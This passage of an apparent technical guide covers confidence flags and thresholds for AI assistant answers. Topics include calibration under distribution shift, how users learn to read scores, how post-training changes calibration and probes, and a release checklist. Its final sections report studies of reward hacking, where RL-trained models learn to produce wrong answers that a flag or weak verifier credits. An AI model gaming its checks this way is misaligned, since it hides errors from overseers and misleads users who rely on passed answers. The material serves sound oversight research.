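All these methods assume that future outputs resemble the labelled ones. *Learn then Test* requires independent draws from one distribution. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which means that the labelled outputs and the new one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. A random audit ensures this for the week from which the overseer drew it. Applying the threshold to the following week is an assumption, and no amount of labels from the old week can test it. (Methods that keep adjusting the threshold as new labels arrive need less.)

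An input shift breaks the guarantee if the new mix contains more answers of the kind the flag handles badly. When complaints at the bank rose from 10% to 40% of messages, the error rate among passed answers rose from 1.8% to 8.0%. If complaints had become rarer, the error rate would have fallen and stayed within the limit, but the threshold would have been stricter than necessary.

When the shift changes only how often each kind of input occurs, the overseer can correct for it by weighting the old labels. Complaints are now four times as common, so each labelled complaint counts as 4, and each routine message counts as 60/90, or 0.67. With these weights, the old week's passed answers contain 7,416 correct and 648 wrong ones, which gives the right figure of 8.0% without new labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a weighted version of conformal risk control keeps its guarantee if the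 weights are right and correctness depends on the input in the same way as before. The method can't help with a subject that was missing from the audit, since there are no old answers to weight.

Without such knowledge, the guarantee is much weaker. If a new answer is independent of the labelled ones, its expected loss can exceed the limit by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For the bank it is 0.3, because the share of complaints rose by 30 points. The bound therefore allows the share of answers that are passed and wrong to rise from 1.5% to 31.5%, although it actually rose to only 5.4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an even looser bound, which adds up the distances for all the labelled outputs.

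Model shift breaks the assumption more directly, because all the labels are for answers from the old system. After an update, the guarantee doesn't cover the new answers, even if they are better. After a checker shift, the guarantee still holds, but only for the old standard.

### What errors and reviews cost

The 2% limit has so far been assumed, but an overseer can derive a limit from the cost of a review and the cost of an error. Suppose a review takes ten minutes and costs $10, or $60 an hour, and the reviewer always corrects a wrong answer. If an error that reaches a customer costs $500, a review is worth its cost when the answer has more than a 10/500 = 2% chance of being wrong. This is Chow's rule, with the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error as the penalty for rejection.

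The rule applies to each answer, whereas the overseer's limit applies to the average of all passed answers. At a threshold of 0.8 the average error is 1.5%, but among the 200 audited answers with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 it is 3%. Reviewing those 200 would cost $2,000 and prevent six errors worth $3,000. The total costs for the 800 audited answers are as follows:

| Cost of an error | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
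|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | **$5,500** | $6,500 | $7,400 |
| $250 | $4,750 | **$4,250** | $4,400 |
| $150 | $4,450 | $3,350 | **$3,200** |

The lowest-cost threshold, in bold, gives an average error of 0.75%, 1.5% or 1.8% among passed answers. With this flag, a 2% limit on the average makes sense if an error costs about 15 times as much as a review, but it is too lax if an error costs 50 times as much.

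Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only 70% of them, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.7 × $500 × the probability of an error, so it pays for itself only when that probability is above 2.9%. Most organisations can only guess at these costs, and some errors, such as a wrong drug dose, have no agreed price. The overseer can still work backwards from a proposed threshold to the price it implies for an error, and ask whether anyone would defend that price.

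The overseer can use the same figures to decide whether to label more answers. Moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 would save 3,000 reviews a week, or 500 hours. If the true error rate at 0.8 is 1.5%, an audit of about 4,400 passed answers has roughly an 80% chance of bringing the upper bound on the error rate below 2%. The audit would take about 730 hours, which the overseer would recover in a week and a half of reduced reviewing.

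### How people learn to read a score

A confidence score helps people only if they interpret it correctly, but they can learn to correct for a miscalibrated one. For *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) recruited 200 people online and showed each 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each animation, participants saw an AI's prediction of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the prediction was correct and got immediate feedback. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the scores related to correctness.

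Half of the predictions were correct in every group, but the confidence scores differed. The best cut-off for accepting a prediction was 0.5 for the standard scores, 0.75 for the over-confident ones and 0.25 for the under-confident ones. A fourth group saw reversed scores, where high confidence meant that the prediction was probably wrong. An ideal observer could have used the scores to tell correct from wrong predictions 97% of the time.

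| Scores | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Over-confident | 55% | 87% |
| Under-confident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, participants did as well with over- or under-confident scores as with standard ones. The over-confident group accepted 62% of the wrong predictions at first but only 19% by the end. Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which the logit of a person's trust is an intercept plus a slope times the logit of the score. Platt scaling uses the same formula, so participants were in effect fitting its intercept and slope from experience.

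Reversed scores were much harder to use. By the end, 44% of the group that saw them were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. These participants had mostly learned to ignore the score rather than reverse it.

Most real users have worse conditions for learning than the participants, who received an immediate verdict on every prediction. Half of those predictions were wrong, and the session lasted about nine minutes. Li and Steyvers point out that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder. Rare errors would also make it harder. At an error rate of 1.8%, a user who found out whether 50 passed answers were correct would have a 40% chance of seeing no errors. The experiment therefore doesn't justify leaving a score miscalibrated in the hope that users will adapt.

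### What people do with a confident prediction

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), an experiment by economists at MIT and the Wharton School, tested whether people make good use of a calibrated score. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned money for correct answers. For each statement, GPT-4o supplied a probability that it was true, which the researchers had recalibrated against the statements' true/false labels.

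In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the probability every time. They were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while following it would have been right only half the time. But when it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had followed it.

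Agarwal and colleagues call this under-response and trace it to people's overconfidence in their own information. Participants gave the AI's probability about the right weight but trusted their own impressions too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. This explanation depends on assumptions about how people combine the AI's probability with their own impressions, whereas the losses in accuracy come directly from the data.

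People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with a probability of 1 than on one with a probability of 0.5, though some of that difference may arise because statements on which the AI is confident are slightly easier for people too. The second stage gives a cleaner comparison because each participant saw some statements with the probability and some without. Showing it reduced the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. That average includes statements on which the AI was unsure, where people had little reason to relax. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort had only a modest effect on accuracy.

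The second stage also compared five ways of dividing the work. Where the system decided some statements itself, the accuracy includes those decisions.

| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability for the statement | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the full probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
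| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Participants did as well with three levels as with the full probability. Agarwal and colleagues call this policy "Stoplight", but participants saw the average probability for each level (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) and no colours or words, so the result doesn't show that people would read a green light as 0.81.

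### A number or a pass-or-withhold label

The fact-checking results support using a pass-or-withhold label that the system acts on. Accuracy was higher when people never saw the confident cases than when they could overrule the AI on them. For the other cases, showing people the probability raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. An overseer who wants passed answers to go out unchecked therefore gains little by having people glance at them. People will pay less attention to these answers, and some of their changes will make correct answers wrong.

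The cut-offs from that experiment don't suit a strict limit, however. They maximise overall accuracy, so the AI decides cases in which it has up to a 33% chance of being wrong. The participants were also members of the public who spent under a minute on each statement, and specialists may add much more than they did. The benefit of human review also depends on the AI's quality. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best division of work would still send a substantial share of cases to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

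Showing a number has advantages over showing a label when errors have more serious consequences for some users than for others, or when the score may drift. A user for whom errors are serious can apply a cut-off of 0.95 while a colleague applies 0.8, but neither can do this if a label hides the score. The over-confident scores from Li and Steyvers show the advantage under drift. A label that passed every score above 0.5 would have passed nearly all the correct predictions and half of the wrong ones, so a person following it would have been right about 75% of the time. Participants who saw the numbers started lower, at 55%, but reached 87%. They could adjust the cut-off themselves, which only the overseer can do with a label.

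It is reasonable to show most users only the label and reserve the score for the overseer, the auditors and users for whom mistakes have unusual consequences. If the display needs more than a label, three levels, each with a stated error rate, are probably enough.

### Changing a flag that people have learned to read

Improving a score can mislead people who have already learned to read it. Suppose users have worked with the over-confident scores for months and learned to reject anything below 0.75. The developer then recalibrates the scores, so that the best cut-off is 0.5 and correct predictions typically score about 0.73. With the distributions from the experiment, a user who kept the old cut-off would reject 58% of the correct predictions, and overall accuracy would fall to about 71%, even though the ranking is unchanged and the calibration is better. Li and Steyvers didn't change the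 scores partway through a session, so how quickly people would adapt remains unknown.

A label is easier to keep stable than a displayed number. If "pass" has always meant at most 2% errors, the overseer can recalibrate the score, replace the probe or move the threshold without users having to learn anything new, as long as the overseer certifies the new threshold against the same limit. If the limit changes, users need to know. When the scale of a displayed number changes, the overseer should announce it, make the new scale look different from the old one, and give users practice cases with immediate feedback.

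The most dangerous change is reversing the score's direction. If a developer replaces a risk score, where 0.9 means "probably wrong", with a reliability score, where 0.9 means "probably correct", everyone who learned the old scale faces the reversed condition. Nearly half of the participants failed to master that condition in 50 trials, even with feedback after every one. The developer can avoid this by subtracting the new score from 1 and displaying the result on the old scale.

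## Rechecking the flag when the model is updated

A flag can behave differently after a model update even if nobody edits it, because its score is usually computed from the model whose outputs it flags. Further training alters the model's token probabilities, the spread of its sampled answers and its activations, so the scores shift while the threshold stays the same.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested a system in which a model answered trivia questions and was then asked whether each answer was correct. The system looked up sources if the probability of "yes" was below a threshold. With the open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a threshold of 0.7, it looked up sources for 29% of questions. After the model was trained further, the same threshold led to look-ups for 58% of questions, although the model's accuracy without sources had barely changed (54% before, 53% after).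 A flag based on this score and threshold would have withheld twice as many answers after the training.

### Why the kind of training matters

Next-token training rewards a model for matching frequencies. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that 70% of the training texts continue a certain kind of question with answer A and 30% with answer B, and that nothing in the question shows which will follow. If the model gives A a probability of *q*, its average loss is

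−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The expected loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 0.93 at *q* = 0.95. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on example answers, so it also pulls probabilities towards the frequencies in its data.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, and that A is correct 70% of the time and the alternative 30%. If the model answers A with probability *q*, its expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This is highest at *q* = 1, so the best policy is always to answer A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time. The usual algorithms, PPO and GRPO, limit how much a single update can change the model, but repeated updates still concentrate probability on the favoured answer.

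Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

−ln *σ*(*β* ln(*r*₁/*r*₂)),

where *σ*(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), *β* is a setting chosen by the developer, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. If people prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of A against B by (0.8/0.2)^(1/*β*). With *β* = 0.1, a common choice, that is 4¹⁰, or about a million. Training normally stops long before this point, but it moves the probabilities in that direction for a preference that one person in five doesn't share.

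Changing a threshold has little effect when most scores are close to 0 or 1. This was the case in the look-up system with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose last training stage was reinforcement learning. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of look-ups only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

### When agreement among samples should be calibrated

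*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of where calibration should appear without training for it. The paper's confidence score measures agreement among samples. Nakkiran and colleagues group 50 answers to a question by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence in that group's answer. They call a model semantically calibrated if this score is calibrated.

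Their argument has three steps:

1. A miscalibrated model could reduce its loss with a simple adjustment. Suppose that it is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%. Scaling down every wording of its main answer, so that their total probability is 60%, reduces the average loss by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect semantic calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left.
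2. Next-token training finds the improvements that are easy to learn. This is an assumption with partial theoretical support.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely its answer is to fall into each group. It doesn't need to know which group is correct. For this step they prove a weaker version of the claim.

The theory predicts that base models, which have had only next-token training, are calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO, though it doesn't rule this out. Models can also be miscalibrated when they reason step by step, because they often can't predict their final answer until they have worked through the problem.

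These predictions largely held in more than 650 evaluations, which covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four collections of maths and factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. When the base models reasoned step by step on maths questions, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

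Nakkiran and colleagues also describe a check that needs no true labels. They train a small adapter to predict the model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Among Qwen2.5 base models on school maths problems, those whose adapters predicted this distribution well tended to be better calibrated. A developer could use the check as an early warning after supervised fine-tuning, but the theory behind it doesn't cover models trained with rewards or preferences, as most deployed assistants have been.

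### Mixed results after supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can greatly change how well a flag works. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence scores before and after fine-tuning, using six models and three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading questions and maths problems. Of the 216 combinations, 112 got worse (43 of them statistically significantly) and 104 got better (47 significantly).

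The paper calls its measure calibration, but the measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures discrimination. The method rejects outputs one by one, from the lowest confidence up, and records the average quality of those that remain. The result is the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if the scores order the outputs perfectly, 0 if they do as well as chance, and negative if they do worse.

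The almost even split between better and worse is probably misleading. The reported changes for token probability and token entropy are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for the model BART on reading questions. High entropy means low confidence, so the two should move together once entropy's sign is reversed. The analysis seems not to have reversed it, and seven of the 12 scores seem to have this problem. With the signs of those seven reversed, 71 of the 72 changes for BART, Flan-T5 and Llama 3.1-8B on translation and reading are improvements, and all 36 on maths are deteriorations. If this interpretation is right, the effect of fine-tuning depended mainly on the task.

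Some of the models weren't yet doing the task before fine-tuning, so their scores at that point may have meant little. *Confident in a Confidence Score* therefore also compared the first round of fine-tuning with the last. The ratio fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of these falls were significant. Drops from one round to the next still reached 0.29, and the best score for a model sometimes changed during training. A check on an intermediate version therefore can't replace a check on the version that the developer releases.

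Token probabilities also tended to rise during fine-tuning whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1-8B on reading questions, confidence rose while quality fell for 51% of outputs, and the opposite happened for 12%. One likely reason is that fine-tuning raises the probability of text that resembles its examples. The paper found a small but significant relation between confidence and similarity to the training data on reading and maths. The details of training probably affect the result too. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller updates on high-loss batches preserved calibration better than standard fine-tuning.

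Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found clearer improvements in discrimination in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*. They fine-tuned three models on each of three collections of factual questions and tested each resulting model on the collection it was trained on. With full fine-tuning, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose in all nine combinations, by 0.05 to 0.14. The probability of the most likely answer also became a better signal in all nine, but average token entropy became a worse signal in three. Accuracy rose by only a few points.

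Hu and colleagues link the improvement to answers that varied less in length across samples. When answers have a uniform format, differences between samples are more likely to be differences in substance. Prompting one of the models to give short answers didn't reproduce the gains on open factual questions. The results are encouraging for an assistant fine-tuned on the questions it will receive, but they don't show how fine-tuning affects its flag on other questions.

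### Three kinds of training compared on one model

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further in three ways on the same data and tested it on seven tasks. For multiple-choice tasks, the score was the probability of the chosen option. For the others, it was the probability of "yes" when the model judged its own answer. The table gives averages over the tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE, in points |
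|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 3.4 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 13.5 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 11.7 |

After GRPO, the average AUROC was practically unchanged, with rises on four tasks and falls on three, and the ECE fell on all seven. The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but these results don't support that for GRPO. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. If confidence scores are too high and don't change, more correct answers narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. The size of the change fits this explanation, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the ECE fell by 2.8.

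The model had also already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that another round did little further damage, but not how much harm a first round does. Supervised fine-tuning had an advantage too, because its training data included the yes-or-no question about the model's own answers and so taught the model the score that the test measured. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers alone may not have the same effect.

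DPO on maths problems best shows why ranking and calibration should be checked separately. Accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8% and ECE improved from 6.9 to 4.7 points, but AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63. A developer who looked only at accuracy and ECE would have approved an update that made the score much worse at identifying wrong answers.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

The effect of training also depends on when the system reads the score. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. They used supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions for one, reinforcement learning with GRPO for another, and on-policy distillation for the third, in which the model writes its own solutions and a larger model supplies target probabilities for each token. Their confidence score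 was high when the model concentrated its probability on a single next token.

This score is meant to predict, before the model starts reasoning, which problems it will solve. Its average AUROC on four maths benchmarks was 0.59 for the original model, 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.64 after distillation and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. The 0.32 means that the last model was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. A flag that used this score to choose which questions to send to a person would have tended to send the wrong ones. Reversing the score would be a risky fix, because its AUROC on one benchmark was 0.46, close to chance.

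The supervised version gave the clearest signal for stopping bad solutions partway through reasoning on competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, cutting token use to 30% of the original by stopping low-confidence solutions raised accuracy from 19% to 27%.

The order of the versions changed again after reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the most confident 10% and took the most common answer among them. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the reinforcement-learning version but lowered it by about five points for the other two. The gain doesn't show that a single threshold would work across questions, because the test compared solutions to the same problem, while a flag has to compare answers to different questions.

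The versions also differed in which part of a solution had informative confidence scores. After reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only after the model had committed to an approach. After distillation, it was informative early on, but later in the solution wrong answers could score higher than right ones. A flag that averages confidence over the whole solution mixes these parts, so an update can make it unreliable even if confidence is still informative in one of them.

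### Probes on updated models

Updating the model can affect a probe in two ways. The activations may no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones as well as before, and the direction that separates them may have changed.

To test for the loss of separation, Hu and colleagues used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights, and then trained a new probe on each resulting model. On trivia questions, the new probes had a higher AUROC than the original model's probe in all nine combinations of model and method, though for one model the gain was at most 0.001. On a second collection of open questions, AUROC fell in all nine, by 0.01 to 0.05. On reading questions, it rose for two models and fell for one. The new probes were all trained with fresh labels, so an old probe left in place could do worse.

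In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one an instruction-tuned chat model and the other a reasoning model trained on another model's solutions. The probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts from XSTest, where harmless and harmful requests contain the same alarming words, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second collection, OR-Bench.

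The probes kept their ranking even though the direction between harmless and harmful prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Such a turn need not do much damage, because if both groups of prompts form round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle *θ* keeps a share cos *θ* of the separation between them. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.90. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than this formula predicts. The size of the angle didn't predict the change in AUROC, so a developer has to test the probe itself.

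The probes' ranking stayed stable, but their error rates at a fixed threshold did not. At the default threshold, they wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Changing the prompts had a larger effect. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

These results may be too optimistic for a reliability flag, because training can change which questions a model answers correctly, whereas a request is equally harmful whichever model receives it. Tsatsos also didn't test models trained only by reinforcement learning, because the available ones had hardly changed from their base models. An overseer can avoid the problem of moving activations by keeping the old model and using it to read the new model's answers. Obeso and colleagues' experiments similarly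 used one model to read another's text.

### The release check

An overseer will probably have to measure all this, since developers rarely publish it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports or model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. Even a published figure would apply only to the score and test questions the developer chose.

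A release check can go as follows:

1. Freeze the old flag. Save the way it computes the score, any probe weights, the prompts and sampling settings, the recalibration map and the threshold, along with the old model's labelled answers.
2. Run the new model over those old answers without letting it rewrite them, and compute the score for each. This shows whether the score has changed for identical text. It works for token probabilities, the probability of "yes" and probes, but agreement needs new samples.
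3. Let the new model answer the old questions and a random sample of current ones, and obtain true labels for its answers.
4. Compare the ranking, using the AUROC and the shares of correct and wrong answers that pass. Do this for each important type of question as well as overall.
5. Compare the calibration, using the average score and the accuracy within each range of scores.
6. Keep the flag, recalibrate it or rebuild it.

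Comparing how the score performs on the old and new answers helps locate a fault. If it still ranks the old answers well but fails on the new ones, the new model is probably making errors that the signal doesn't detect. If it fails on both, the signal itself has changed. The decision to release should depend on the results for the new answers, because the flag will be used on those.

Reusing old labels saves time. Suppose the overseer has labels for 800 old answers and the new model gives the same answer to 720 of the questions. If the standard of correctness hasn't changed, only the other 80 answers need new labels. At ten minutes each, that takes about 13 hours, compared with 133 for the full set. The overseer still needs the fresh sample of current questions, because the old questions may no longer be typical and some may be in the training data.

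Three invented updates show how the results can lead to different decisions. In each, the assistant's accuracy rises from 90% to 92% and the overseer keeps the same threshold. The pass rates in the next-to-last column assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Update | AUROC | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Error among passed outputs | Highest pass rate within the 2% limit | Decision |
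|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 90% | 15% | 1.4% | 88% | Keep |
| B | 0.95 | 97% | 33% | 2.9% | 88% | Recalibrate |
| C | 0.80 | 90% | 54% | 5.0% | 47% | Rebuild |

Update B raised all the scores without changing their order, so a new recalibration map and a higher threshold will restore the flag. Update C made the scores less reliable at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A stricter threshold would meet the limit, but the flag would then pass fewer than half of the answers, so the overseer should look for a better signal or train a new probe. In both cases the new model is more accurate than the old one, but if the flag were left unchanged, users would see more errors among the answers marked as safe to use.

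Small differences in AUROC may be due to chance. With 800 labelled answers, of which about 64 are wrong, the margin of error around an AUROC of 0.95 is between 0.02 and 0.03. A drop to 0.93 is therefore weak evidence that the update has made the flag less reliable, while a drop to 0.80 is strong evidence. A drop on one type of question, such as complaints, justifies labelling more answers even if the overall AUROC looks normal.

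The flag's guarantee applied to the old model's answers and doesn't carry over to the updated model. Update A's true error is 1.4%, and the overseer would need to label about 3,300 passed answers to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 2%. The overseer needn't delay the release until then. A stricter threshold that lets few errors through can be certified with far fewer labels, so the overseer can start with that threshold and certify a looser one later on a separate sample.

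The check also assumes that the new model wasn't trained to pass the flag. If it was, it may have learned to produce wrong answers that pass.

### Comparing versions without labels

An overseer can compare the old and new models on unlabelled questions before reviewers check any answers. The comparison shows how many answers changed, how far the scores moved and how many outputs now pass. In the table above, update B raises the pass rate from 82.5% to 92%, which would be a clear reason to investigate.

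Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, turn such a comparison into a certificate. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a cryptographic hash of the declaration so that nobody can alter it later. After training, the old and updated models process the same traffic, and every changed decision outside the declared scope counts as leakage. If leakage is low enough, the developer can certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of decisions outside the scope have changed.

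Their test lets the developer check the results continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, but it needs more samples than a test with a sample size fixed in advance. For the 5% limit, their formula requires 158 inputs outside the scope with no changed decisions, compared with 59 for the fixed-size test.

Usama and Qadir tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. After ordinary fine-tuning for a subject or policy with small adapters, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were within the declared scope. Adding a training term that kept the new model's decisions close to the old one's on unlabelled prompts reduced leakage outside that scope three- to sevenfold for most such updates. Those updates could then qualify for the certificate with a few hundred to a few thousand samples,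 though one of two models lost part of a small gain on medical questions.

The certificate helps the overseer decide where a reliability flag needs new labels. If an update barely changed the decisions on legal questions, the old labels for those questions mostly still apply. The overseer must check the scores separately, because an update can change the model's confidence without changing any of its answers.

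Without labels, the comparison can't show whether the changes are good. If 10% of answers differ, accuracy may have risen by ten points, fallen by ten points or stayed the same. One medical update to a Qwen model changed 9.9% of decisions outside its scope. Accuracy there rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of decisions switched between right and wrong, so about 4.4% became right and 3.3% became wrong.

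Such a swap can make a flag less reliable even when accuracy improves. Suppose the assistant in the running example changes in the same way, so that 528 answers a week become right and 396 become wrong. If the flag passes half of the newly wrong answers and treats all the others as before, the error rate among passed outputs rises from 1.8% to about 2.9%. The unlabelled comparison would show that many answers had changed, but finding the additional errors would require true labels.

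The method is also little use for open-ended conversation. Usama and Qadir found that processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses. The method certified no update on such conversations. Anyone overseeing a chat assistant therefore has to measure this variation first, by comparing the old model with itself, and still needs labelled answers from the new model.

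## When the flag itself is used in training

A developer with a working flag may also want to use it to train the model. Rewarding the model for outputs that the flag passes tends to make the flag less reliable, but rewarding it for accurately reporting its own reliability can improve the score behind the flag, if someone checks the answers properly.

### How a reward for passing makes errors harder to catch

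Suppose the assistant in the running example always answers 10,800 of the week's questions correctly and can't answer the other 1,200. As before, the flag passes 90% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. The developer gives each answer a reward of 1 if the flag passes it and 0 otherwise.

1. The assistant writes several answers to each question. They differ in wording, detail and tone, so some pass and others don't.
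2. Training makes the passing answers more likely. It compares answers to the same question, so the assistant can't earn more by switching to easier questions.
3. On a question that the assistant can't answer, every passing answer is an error that the flag misses. These errors become more common, and the ones that the flag catches become rarer.
4. The next round starts from the new mix of answers and pushes it further in the same direction.

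The table shows the result if each round triples the odds that an answer passes.

| Rounds of training | Pass rate | Share of wrong answers that pass | Error among passed outputs | Wrong share of newly passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 15% | 1.8% | – |
| 1 | 90.2% | 35% | 3.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 61% | 6.5% | 56% |
| 3 | 97.9% | 83% | 8.4% | 74% |

The reward rises by 15 points while accuracy stays at 90%. The threshold and the flag's software are also the same as before.

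Such a reward can also make the assistant more accurate. On a question that the assistant gets right half of the time, one round would raise its accuracy from 50% to 68%, because correct answers pass more often. A rising reward may therefore reflect better answers, more errors that pass, or both, and we can't tell which from the reward alone.

### Which mistakes a model can learn to use

In reinforcement learning research, a verifier is the program or model that checks answers to determine the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce the error.

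Random errors mostly slow learning down. They multiply the training signal by Youden's *J*, just as a fallible judge's errors multiply measured changes in accuracy. For the flag in the example, *J* is 0.90 − 0.15, or 0.75. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on maths problems even with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

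Errors that depend on some feature of the answer are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier for arithmetic problems that accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when the verifier was faultless. When the keyword worked only half of the time, the model didn't learn to use it, presumably because correct answers earned more reward. But a 50% chance of reward would be an improvement on questions that a model nearly always gets wrong, so a model probably first learns to exploit a flag on hard questions. Most flags also give the same answer the same score each time, so they miss the same errors every time.

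### Weak and strong verifiers on open questions

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this process on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a verifier model judged the answer to meet. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately in each field, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts were not used in the reward.

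Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the verifier had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak verifier, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept rising, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

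This was hard to predict from a test before training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria. Those rates describe only the answers the model wrote before training, and training pushes the model toward answers that receive higher rewards.

The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate benchmark. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest reward from the weak verifier would have released a worse model than the one from step 200.

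A better verifier doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. The strong verifier could apply only the rubric's criteria, which mostly rewarded answers for including certain content. Judges who compared whole answers without a rubric still preferred the original model on 78% of prompts. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

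### A test with an exact checker

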